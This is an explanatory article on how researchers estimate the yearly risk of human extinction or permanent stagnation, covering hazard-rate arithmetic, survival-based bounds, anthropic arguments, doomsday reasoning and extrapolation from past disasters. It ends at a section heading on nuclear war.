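# The yearly risk of human extinction and permanent stagnation from technology: how it is estimated and whether it is rising

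## Extinction, permanent stagnation and the meaning of a yearly rate

An existential risk is a risk that everyone dies or that civilisation permanently loses most of what it could have become. For nearly all of human history, such risks came from nature, for example from asteroids or supervolcanoes. Nuclear weapons added a technological risk in the twentieth century, and researchers now also worry about engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually state the risk for a long period, most often "this century", but it can also be stated for a single year. The yearly risk is the chance that humanity's own technology wipes it out or leaves it permanently stuck within the next twelve months, given that neither has happened yet.

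That chance is a hazard rate (or yearly rate), meaning the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates for deaths, and engineers use them for machine failures. For existential risk, they matter most in decisions about timing, such as whether to hold back a dangerous technology, because each year of waiting carries its own risk. But a hazard rate needs a well-defined event, and "existential catastrophe" covers several different events.

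### Bostrom's four classes

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which means having capabilities close to the most that physics and resources allow. A mature civilisation would be able to quickly settle space with self-replicating probes, rework human biology and build superintelligent minds, whether or not it chose to.

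In this scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity, and permanent stagnation means that it survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value. Bostrom's example is a rich, capable world run by machines that have no conscious experience. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in a good state but then permanently ruins its prospects. Bostrom includes this class mainly for completeness, because a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies and few dangerous inventions left to make would be hard to ruin.

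Stagnation comes in three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its economy and technology and never regains them. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so this scenario needs an explanation of why they would not. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it stands today. Recurrent collapse is an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding. It needs an unusual cause that is strong enough to bring down global civilisation, too weak to kill everybody, and reliable enough to strike again whenever people rebuild, whatever they have learned, so each extra cycle makes the scenario less likely.

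Even permanent stagnation would eventually end. The brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and a civilisation that never learned to leave will probably die out. In that sense permanent stagnation is extinction after a very long delay, but the people living in the meantime would have good reason to care about the difference.

Extinction and stagnation both have purely descriptive criteria, as Bostrom points out, which helps anyone estimating their rates. People with opposite moral views could agree on whether humans were still alive and whether their technology had stopped short of maturity, but calling a mature civilisation "flawed" requires a value judgement. Some writers use "stagnation" for every existential risk short of extinction, including flawed futures, so estimating the rate of stagnation in this broader sense also requires value judgements.

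Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so our descendants could change beyond recognition without humanity going extinct. MichaelA (2020), in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, gives the same broad reading to the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If machines killed every human being and then built a thriving civilisation of their own, most people would call that extinction. But if extinction means the death of all humans with no successors, the case belongs under flawed realisation instead, assuming the machines' future is a bad one.

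### Where lock-in fits

A lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. The term describes how a world gets stuck, not the condition it gets stuck in, so lock-in isn't a fifth class of existential risk. A stable global regime that blocked new technology would produce a plateau, and Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical control of people's minds might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. A regime with equally firm control that developed new technology might reach technological maturity with its bad values intact, which would be a flawed realisation. Ord, in an interview with Fitch, describes "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian government, which could be either a plateau or a flawed realisation.

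Not every lock-in would be a catastrophe. The research organisation Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a longer paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become locked in during the coming century. MacAskill and Assadi reject treating futures as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. If they are right, many lock-ins would be mediocre, which would be a lasting loss but not one that clearly belongs in Bostrom's table. An estimate of the yearly risk of lock-in could therefore be much higher than an estimate of the yearly risk of permanent stagnation, even if both are based on the same view of what is likely to happen.

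The word "permanent" is also imprecise. Bostrom concedes that the longer a plateau or a cycle of collapses lasts, the more likely it is to end, in either maturity or extinction. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* goes further and finds little reason to draw a sharp line between states humanity can recover from and states it can't. That objection seems right. One can address it by giving a stalled world an exit rate, the chance per year that it starts progressing again, and using "permanent" only when that rate is close to zero.

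### From a century to a year

Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) for the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by then. In a short interval dt, a world that has survived so far runs a risk of λ(t)dt, so the chance of survival shrinks by λ(t)S(t)dt. Starting from S(0) = 1, this gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

The cumulative risk, the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period, is 1 − S(t). In an economic model of technology and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same formula. (They give the name "cumulative risk" to the integral itself, which can be larger than 1 and so isn't a probability.)

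If the rate is constant, the conversion is easy. A 10% risk over a century means exp(−100λ) = 0.9, so λ = −ln(0.9)/100, or about 0.105% a year. That is roughly 1 in 950. Simply dividing 10% by 100 gives 0.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. It stops being close when the risk is high:

| Cumulative risk over a century | Divided by 100 | Constant yearly rate that produces it | Century risk if the divided figure were the true rate |
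|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.105% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.223% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.693% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 59% |

Dividing a century's risk by 100 does not give the yearly rate, because a world can end only once. Each year's risk applies only to the worlds that remain, and in the last row most of them are gone before the century ends. Destroying 90% of worlds in a hundred years therefore requires a higher yearly rate than division gives. Multiplying a yearly rate by 100 fails for the same reason. A rate of 2% a year gives a risk of about 86% over a century, not 200%.

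Yearly rates for separate causes can be added. If nuclear war alone would give a 10% risk per century, and engineered pandemics alone would give the same, the two yearly rates sum to 0.211%, and the combined risk over the century is 19%.

A more serious problem is that an estimate for a whole century doesn't show how the risk is spread across the years. A steady risk of 0.105% a year gives a 10% risk over the century, but so does a risk of 1.05% a year for one decade followed by ninety years of no risk. Estimating this year's risk from a century figure therefore requires a view about how the risk changes over time, and much of the disagreement over existential risk is about this.

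Extrapolating a yearly rate over thousands of years can give implausible results. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year to work out how much to discount the future. Over a century this comes to 9.5%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, extends the same assumption to get a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The critique accepts the century figure as plausible but considers the other two far too pessimistic.

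Part of the problem is that nobody knows the rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom the critique cites, thinks Stern's number is at least ten times too high. Suppose the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. Averaging the two rates first, to 0.055%, gives a chance of only 0.4%. The two methods give nearly the same cumulative risk over a single century (5.3% and 5.4%), but they differ greatly over long periods because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the rate was low all along.

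The yearly rate is also a degree of belief. Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be the credence an ideally reasonable observer would have given present evidence. He compares the situation to standing outside a cave that may contain a lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for someone who can't tell. An estimate of λ can therefore fall because the world has become safer or because new evidence has ruled out a suspected danger.

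### State risk and transition risk

The other reason to distrust a constant rate is that humanity faces some dangers only once, when it passes from one condition to another. These are called transition risks, or step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and uses asteroids as an example of state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance of a large strike by 2030 must be higher than the chance of one by 2029. The risk from a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

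Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this difference into their hazard function. Suppose technology rises from one level to a higher one while safety policy stays the same. Under pure state risk, the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, so doubling the pace of development halves the time spent at each level and halves the hazard accumulated along the way. If the hazard is instead proportional to the pace of development, doubling the pace doubles the hazard per year but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner link this second case to the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is a pull of the trigger and the total risk depends only on the number of pulls.

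A civilisation that stopped inventing things would be safe under pure transition risk, but under state risk it would keep the yearly hazard it had when it stopped. If that rate is constant and positive, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly rate might well be lower there, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions of the century one of them would presumably end badly. In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they criticise earlier models for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, which it can't be once any risky technology exists. Permanent stagnation is therefore a catastrophe on Bostrom's list during which the risk of extinction also continues to accumulate.

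Some dangers are hard to classify as state or transition risks. The EA Forum entry argues that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones tend to be transition risks. Since human-made risks are much larger, it concludes that most existential risk lies in transitions. Nuclear weapons are an exception because they are human-made, but the danger from them has lasted for as long as the arsenals have. *Extinction risk and longtermism* groups nuclear war with asteroid strikes for this reason. AI is also hard to classify. The standard example of a transition is the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humanity in practically everything. But *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) adds an "accumulative" kind of AI risk, in which harm builds up gradually instead of arriving in one decisive event. This looks much more like a state risk, and weaker systems could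 produce it.

It therefore helps to split the total into the risk from the launch of superintelligence and a yearly background rate from everything else. The background rate includes the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and AI that matches or beats experts at many tasks without far exceeding humanity in all of them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

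### A one-off risk at an unknown date

A transition risk still contributes to the yearly rate if nobody knows when the transition will come. Suppose superintelligence has an 8% chance of arriving this year and a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. It then adds 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% to this year's risk. With a background rate of 0.1%, it would account for almost 90% of the total.

The yearly rate falls from 0.8% as more worlds pass through the transition. If the chance of arrival stays at 8% in every year that superintelligence has not yet come, then by the tenth year about half of the surviving worlds have already been through the transition and face no further risk from it, so the rate in that year is about 0.4%. Treating the 0.8% as a state risk would wrongly compound it to 55% over a century, when by assumption the launch can never contribute more than 10%.

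The two numbers being multiplied must also refer to the same event. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post from January, used aggregated forecasts to put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026 at 10%. One commenter objected that some of the underlying questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, depended on indicators such as scores in school-level mathematics and the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and that a system could pass those without being dangerous. The post's author replied that a single system able to do all of these tasks would be general enough to automate AI research, and that superintelligence would follow. If the commenter is right, multiplying that 10% by the risk from superintelligence gives a meaningless number. Another commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. If AGI carries a 10% risk when it arrives, the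 post's figure implies a 1% risk in 2026 alone, while the second commenter's implies less than 0.001% for the whole decade.

### What a quoted figure covers

Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question. In a footnote, he cites an informal 2008 poll, mainly of academic experts on global catastrophes, with a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before the century's end, and Stern's figure of 0.1% a year. As constant yearly rates, these are 0.105–0.223%, 0.23% and 0.1%, which appear to roughly agree.

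These figures are answers to different questions. The 10–20% includes stagnation and flawed futures, while the poll's 19% is for extinction alone, so a respondent at the median should have given a higher figure for all three outcomes combined. Stern's number was an input to a discount rate. The figures also depend on the period covered. In 2008, 19% "by the end of the century" was spread over about 92 years, but the same answer given at the end of 2026 would cover only 74 years, which implies a yearly rate of 0.28%.

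Superintelligence can change the result the most. Someone might put the total risk over the next hundred years at 20% and be sure that superintelligence will arrive in that time, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Surviving the century requires surviving both superintelligence and all other dangers, so the chance of surviving the other dangers is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. If those dangers stay constant, the background rate is about 0.118% a year. For someone who also puts the total risk at 20% but thinks superintelligence is impossible, the background rate is 0.223%, nearly twice as high.

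## What humanity's survival so far can show

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the yearly rate of extinction by counting past cases. But natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes have existed throughout human history, and a high yearly rate of extinction from them would probably have ended the species long ago. Humanity's long survival is therefore evidence that the rate from natural dangers is low. Dangerous technology is so recent that surviving it so far rules out only very high rates.

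### The limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together (the "background rate"), including causes nobody has discovered yet. They assumed that this risk is a constant yearly rate μ, so the chance of surviving at least t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. The chance of surviving that long is roughly one in a million at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, one in ten at 1 in 87,000, and 99.8% at 1 in 100 million.

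They took the lowest of these rates as a baseline and calculated how much less likely humanity's survival so far would be at higher rates. They concluded that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.7% and 0.1% per century. The calculation only compares rates with one another, so the conclusion also depends on how likely each rate seemed beforehand. Someone who initially considered 1 in 14,000 a million times more likely than the baseline would end up roughly undecided between the two, but that starting view would be hard to justify.

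A longer record gives a tighter limit. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, which lowers the "probably below" figure to 1 in 870,000 and the "almost certainly below" figure to about 1 in 140,000. However, this record is less directly relevant because a genus can outlive its species, as *Homo* outlived *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked their limits against other records. Mammals have an estimated extinction rate of up to 1.8 per million species-years, which gives a single species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. The median hominin species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on the correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and there were 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

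Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. This matters for the 1 in 87,000 limit because one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. If each of them had been likely to kill everybody, the limit would be badly wrong.

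### The same hazards, a different civilisation

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Baum (2022) objects in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that natural hazards now strike a very different civilisation. A strong solar storm would have done almost no harm to prehistoric people, but it could now knock out power grids and satellites. A pathogen that once killed an isolated band of hunters, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread by plane. Natural events could also start a nuclear war. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

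Baum also points out that the limits apply only to extinction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its modern global form is far younger, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival are little evidence of how easily civilisation could collapse. This matters because a collapse from which humanity never recovers is one route to permanent stagnation.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They calculate that a natural disease could carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by 870 under their tightest limit. Most of the risk would then come from modern conditions. So Baum's examples don't undermine the low rate for purely natural extinction, but they mean that an estimate of the risk from technology should include some disasters that begin with a solar storm or a meteor.

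### Eighty-one years since 1945

The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, so by 2026 humanity had lived with them for about 81 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were constant at about 3.7%, the chance of surviving that long would be 5%. At the usual 95% standard, humanity's survival therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. A risk that high would give a 97.5% chance of extinction over a century, which few people would have believed even without this evidence.

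The record is even less useful for choosing between the rates that people argue about. Humanity would have had a 99.2% chance of surviving the 81 years if the yearly rate were 0.01%, and a 92.2% chance if it were 0.1%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.08. Humanity would have to survive for about 2,560 years for that factor to reach ten.

Technological risk has presumably also varied over time. Humanity's survival limits only the average risk over the period, so the yearly risk could have been close to zero for decades and then reached several per cent last year. The record is even shorter for newer dangers. If a technology became dangerous five years ago, humanity would have had a 5% chance of surviving until now even if the risk had been 45% each year.

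Instead of a limit, one can ask for a best estimate. Statisticians have several formulas, often called rules of succession, for the chance of an event that has had n opportunities to happen and hasn't yet. The best known comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every yearly probability between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start, then after n safe years the chance of a catastrophe in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Other starting assumptions give other answers:

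| Method | Result after n safe years | 200,000 years | 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, all yearly risks equally likely at the start | 1/(n + 2) | 0.0005% | 1.2% |
| Laplace, all risks per century equally likely at the start | 1/(n + 101) | 0.0005% | 0.55% |
| Jeffreys prior, which favours very low and very high risks | 1/(2n + 2) | 0.00025% | 0.61% |
| Rule used by Baum | 1/(3n) | 0.00017% | 0.41% |
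| 95% upper limit, for comparison | about 3/n | 0.0015% | 3.7% |

With 81 years of data, the best estimates differ by a factor of three because of assumptions unrelated to weapons or pathogens. Laplace's estimate of 1.2% a year also implies a 55% chance of extinction within the next hundred years. That chance is so high because Laplace's method treats all yearly risks as equally likely at the start, which amounts to being 99% sure in 1945 that the risk was above 1% a year.

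Baum applies the last of the four rules to both records, using 77 years for nuclear weapons, and gets a yearly risk of 2 in a million for natural extinction and about 0.4% for nuclear weapons. The nuclear figure is roughly two thousand times higher only because the nuclear record is so much shorter. The same rule would give about 0.4% a year for extinction by any other invention of the 1940s, such as the microwave oven. A short record can't rule out a high risk, but it isn't evidence of one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that technology is probably more dangerous than nature, but they concede that this conclusion relies far more on speculation, such as President Kennedy's guess at the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

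### Estimates that fall while the danger stays the same

Uncertainty about the yearly rate also means that the estimated risk should fall as safe years pass, even if the rate itself is constant. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The best estimate for the coming year is the average, about 0.5%. The chance of surviving the next hundred years is 99% at the lower rate and only 37% at the higher one. If those years pass safely, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 27%, and the estimate falls to 0.28%. After 500 safe years, the estimate would be 0.017%.

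The world in this example has not become safer, but anyone who held these even odds in 1945 should still have lowered their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.32% by 2026, regardless of changes in arsenals or treaties.

The estimate can even fall while the danger grows. Suppose that, over the hundred safe years, whichever rate is the true one rises steadily by half, so that the candidates end at 0.015% and 1.5%. The best estimate still drops, from 0.5% to 0.35%. A decline in published estimates is therefore weak evidence that risk is declining, unless the forecasters can point to something in the world that changed. (The same arithmetic applies to years without a lock-in, with the extra difficulty that a lock-in may be hard to recognise.)

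### The anthropic shadow

All of these calculations treat survival as evidence, which some researchers think is a mistake. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to notice, so every observer finds a past without extinction, however dangerous the world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads people to underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories that no observer could ever see.

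In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have people at the end of the period, the share with an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. The survivors find eruptions in about 9% of periods when the true chance is 50%, so they underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that probability estimates drawn from the historical record are completely unreliable for events certain to kill everyone.

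Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose that geologists look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. Given that humanity survived all eleven, finding only one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 as if it is 1/11. This is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Taken together, the evidence favours 1/11, the frequency that the geologists observed, over 1/2 by about 72 to 1.

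Thomas diagnoses base-rate neglect, the error people make when they interpret a medical test without considering how common the disease is. He also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history. She could have found that humans had died out, so their survival is clearly evidence for her that eruptions are rare. A human who has read the same history has the same relevant knowledge, except that he knows "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian". It is hard to see why that difference should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also concluded that the naive estimate is probably fine, though it conceded that many smart people disagree.

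Familiar examples of survivorship bias can mislead here. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their not having had fatal heart attacks is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already survived. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to a hundred, that would be impressive. Nobody picked out the Earth because its inhabitants had survived, and the two sides disagree about whether humanity's position is still like that of the centenarians.

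Thomas's reply assumes, contestably, that people should match their beliefs to known chances once they know who they are. One could instead require the match before a person knows which human being they are. Learning their identity would then shift their beliefs towards worlds with fewer people, where any particular identity is more likely, and the estimated risk would rise. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such a strange starting point. That seems right, because otherwise estimating a coin's bias would require a theory of how its results affect the future population.

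The limit on natural extinction mostly holds even if Thomas is wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested it with models in which early humans could study their own past only after some further development, such as language. If that development happens by chance, the 1 in 14,000 limit loosens by a factor of at most 1.2. This is because people who survived despite a high extinction rate would usually have developed quickly, and so would look back on a short past. The limit fails only if development must take close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of going faster. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. On Thomas's analysis, even the factor of 1.2 is unnecessary, because the chance of developing by now multiplies the likelihood of every extinction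 rate equally.

For technological risks, it makes little practical difference whether survival counts as evidence. If it does, the 81 years since 1945 favour a yearly extinction risk of 0.01% over one of 0.1% by a factor of 1.08, compared with a factor of 1 if it doesn't. The anthropic shadow is also small for disasters that humanity would usually survive. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Q, the chance of surviving one, would be 0.999, and observers in the model would underestimate the probability of nuclear war by about 0.1%.

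### The argument from the Earth's age

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around the selection effect. They considered cosmic disasters that would destroy a planet or permanently sterilise it, including some that physicists had wondered whether particle accelerators might trigger. They reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before disaster had time to strike. Because the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they derived an upper limit of one such disaster per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. Since nature produces the relevant particle collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

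Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found an error in the argument's central step. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so its formation date provides no evidence about the rate. The date would be informative only if a disaster could also prevent planets from forming later, and an asteroid that arrives before a planet exists does not stop it from forming. The argument is more plausible for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would permanently ruin a whole region. Kent adds that the thousandfold margin for accelerators depends on physical assumptions and shrinks to a factor of ten under the most cautious ones. Nobody had shown that the chance of those cautious assumptions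 being right was anywhere near as small as one in a trillion.

If Thomas is right, the formation-date method was unnecessary even for vacuum decay. Using survival directly, he gets an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years between such events, compared with 2.5 billion from the formation-date method at the same 95% standard. Either way, Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war and engineered microbes.

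### Yearly rates from the doomsday argument

Other estimates use humanity's position in its own history. The doomsday argument rests on treating each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the eventual total were 10 trillion or more, anyone alive today would be among the first 1%. According to the argument, that would be surprising, so the total is probably smaller.

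The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the same idea to time in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If the present is a random moment in humanity's existence, the chance that humanity's future will be at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). With a past of 200,000 years, this gives a 95% chance that humanity has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. The implied risk of extinction is currently 1 in 200,000 per year, or 0.0005%.

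In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) counts births instead and gets a rate about 400 times higher. If r people have been born so far, the chance of at least B more births is r/(r + B). With r at 100 billion and 140 million births a year, the chance that humanity ends within the coming year is about 0.14%. Allowing r to be wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction raises this to about 0.17%, which rounds to Simpson's published figure of 0.2% a year. He uses that figure to derive a 13% chance of extinction by 2100 and a median survival time of about 700 years.

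This figure depends only on the birth rate and the number of people born so far. If the birth rate doubled, Simpson's yearly risk would double too, even if every country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Counting births from a later date also raises the figure. If 10 billion people have been born since 1945, counting only them gives a risk of 1.4% a year.

Simpson answers that last point by comparing birth order with latitude. A Scot who knows only how many people were born further south can use that number to estimate how many were born further north, whether the count covers Britain or the whole world. But the Scot can't pick a nearby landmark after the fact and count only the people in between. In Simpson's view, starting the count at the invention of nuclear weapons is the same mistake, since there is always some recent landmark to choose.

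Simpson also answers the most common rebuttal of the doomsday argument, which holds that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, and that this cancels the argument's pessimistic conclusion. He replies that a universe can contain more people by having more civilisations, without any of them lasting longer.

Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, accepts the reasoning for places but not for times, because anyone can look up how people are distributed across places, but we have records only of the past and none of the future. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's rule can fail once the observer knows how long something has already lasted. Suppose someone walks into an hour-long lecture at a random moment. Before they look at a clock, Gott's rule is correct, and there is an even chance that more of the lecture lies ahead than behind. Once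 they learn that it began fifty minutes ago, they know that ten minutes remain, but Gott's rule still gives an even chance of at least fifty more.

Caves shows that knowing something's age only rules out total lifespans shorter than that age. The rest of the forecast comes from what one already believed about how long such things last. He therefore accepts Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Humanity's risk from technology doesn't fit that description, because people know a good deal about when the dangerous technologies arrived and how they work.

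A third figure, 0.3–0.4% a year, comes from the physicist Willard Wells. Aird (2020) included it in a database of published risk estimates, but had not read the book it comes from. Popescu (2009) reports in *Apocalypse When?*, a university news article on a talk by Wells, that Wells drew on survival statistics for businesses and stage productions and put the odds of humanity surviving for many centuries at about 7 to 3. Those odds are compatible with his yearly figure only if the rate soon falls. At 0.35% a year, the chance of survival drops to 70% after about a century and to 17% after five. Wells did expect the rate to fall, because he thought a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation would probably save the species by destroying its technology. An audience member objected that Wells could have chosen countless other data sets that would have contradicted his conclusion.

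Simpson's and Wells's figures are yearly rates, so they fit easily into lists alongside judgements about actual weapons and technologies. Aird's database has eight usable estimates of total risk, with a median of 0.19% a year and a mean of 0.22%. Without Simpson's and Wells's figures, the median falls to 0.13% and the mean to 0.20%.

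## Estimating from past disasters and step-by-step models, with nuclear war as the example

Human extinction has never happened, so some researchers estimate its probability from smaller disasters, which have happened often enough to count. They work out how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, and extend the pattern to one that kills everybody. Others break a single route to extinction, such as nuclear war, into steps and estimate the chance of each one. Both methods can produce a yearly rate, but the estimates vary enormously.

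### Counting disasters that killed 1% of humanity

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one they want to predict. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, which suggests a yearly chance of about 2% for such an event. Six were famines, three were epidemics and two were the world wars.

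Steinhardt estimates a 0.2% chance per year of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Nothing since 1500 has been that deadly (the Second World War, the worst event of the period, killed about 3%), so he fitted a curve to the smaller events. On that curve, a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. His full list has only two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s and the Black Death. Two in roughly two thousand years is 0.1% a year, so the fitted figure is at least plausible.

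Extending the same curve to 100% of humanity would give 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. That rate can't have applied for most of human history, because it is well above the 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered almost certainly too high for natural extinction. Either the curve bends down sharply somewhere beyond the Black Death or the danger is new, and counting disasters can't show which.

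Steinhardt suspects that the list is missing many older events, because the number of recorded disasters jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The list also ends in 1945, but the lack of such events since then is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen. At 2% a year, there would still be about a 20% chance of going 81 years without one.

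### From terrorist attacks to extinction

Terrorism offers far more data. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that the death tolls of attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which multiplying the size of an event by a fixed factor always divides its frequency by another fixed factor. Above some minimum size m, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

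P(X ≥ x | X ≥ m) = (x/m)^−(α−1).

*Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and estimated α at 2.4 for attacks that killed ten or more people. Attacks therefore become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths.

They wanted to know whether the September 11 attacks were an outlier. They removed the 2,749 deaths in New York from the data, which left a bombing with about 500 deaths as the largest attack. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York during those 40 years. The power law gave 30–35%, while two other curves that fit the data about equally well gave 19% and 11%. These estimates differed by a factor of about three, even though the extrapolation was only to an event five to six times larger than any other in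 the data.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the power law to the whole human race and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. Clauset and Woodard's published numbers give a lower chance, about 0.5 in a billion. At the average rate for 1968–2007, there would be about 16,600 deadly attacks in 50 years, of which about 8.3%, or roughly 1,370, would kill at least ten people. The chance that any one of those kills 8 billion is (8 billion/10)^−1.4, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³.

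Changing the exponent α by 0.1, its margin of error, changes the estimate by a factor of eight, so a sixfold gap hardly matters. titotal reports that the exponent has varied between about 1.5 and 3 over the years. With the other inputs unchanged, an exponent of 1.5 gives a 5% chance of extinction in 50 years, and an exponent of 3 gives a chance of about 2 in a million billion.

titotal offers the calculation as a warning and advises against taking the result seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line bent slightly downwards, the true figure could be a thousand times lower or less. It could also be far too low, because almost all of the recorded attacks used weapons such as guns and bombs, which can't kill everyone however many attacks there are. An attack that could cause extinction would need a different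 kind of weapon, such as an engineered pathogen, and past bombings contain almost no information about how often people will use one.

### Can a war kill everyone?

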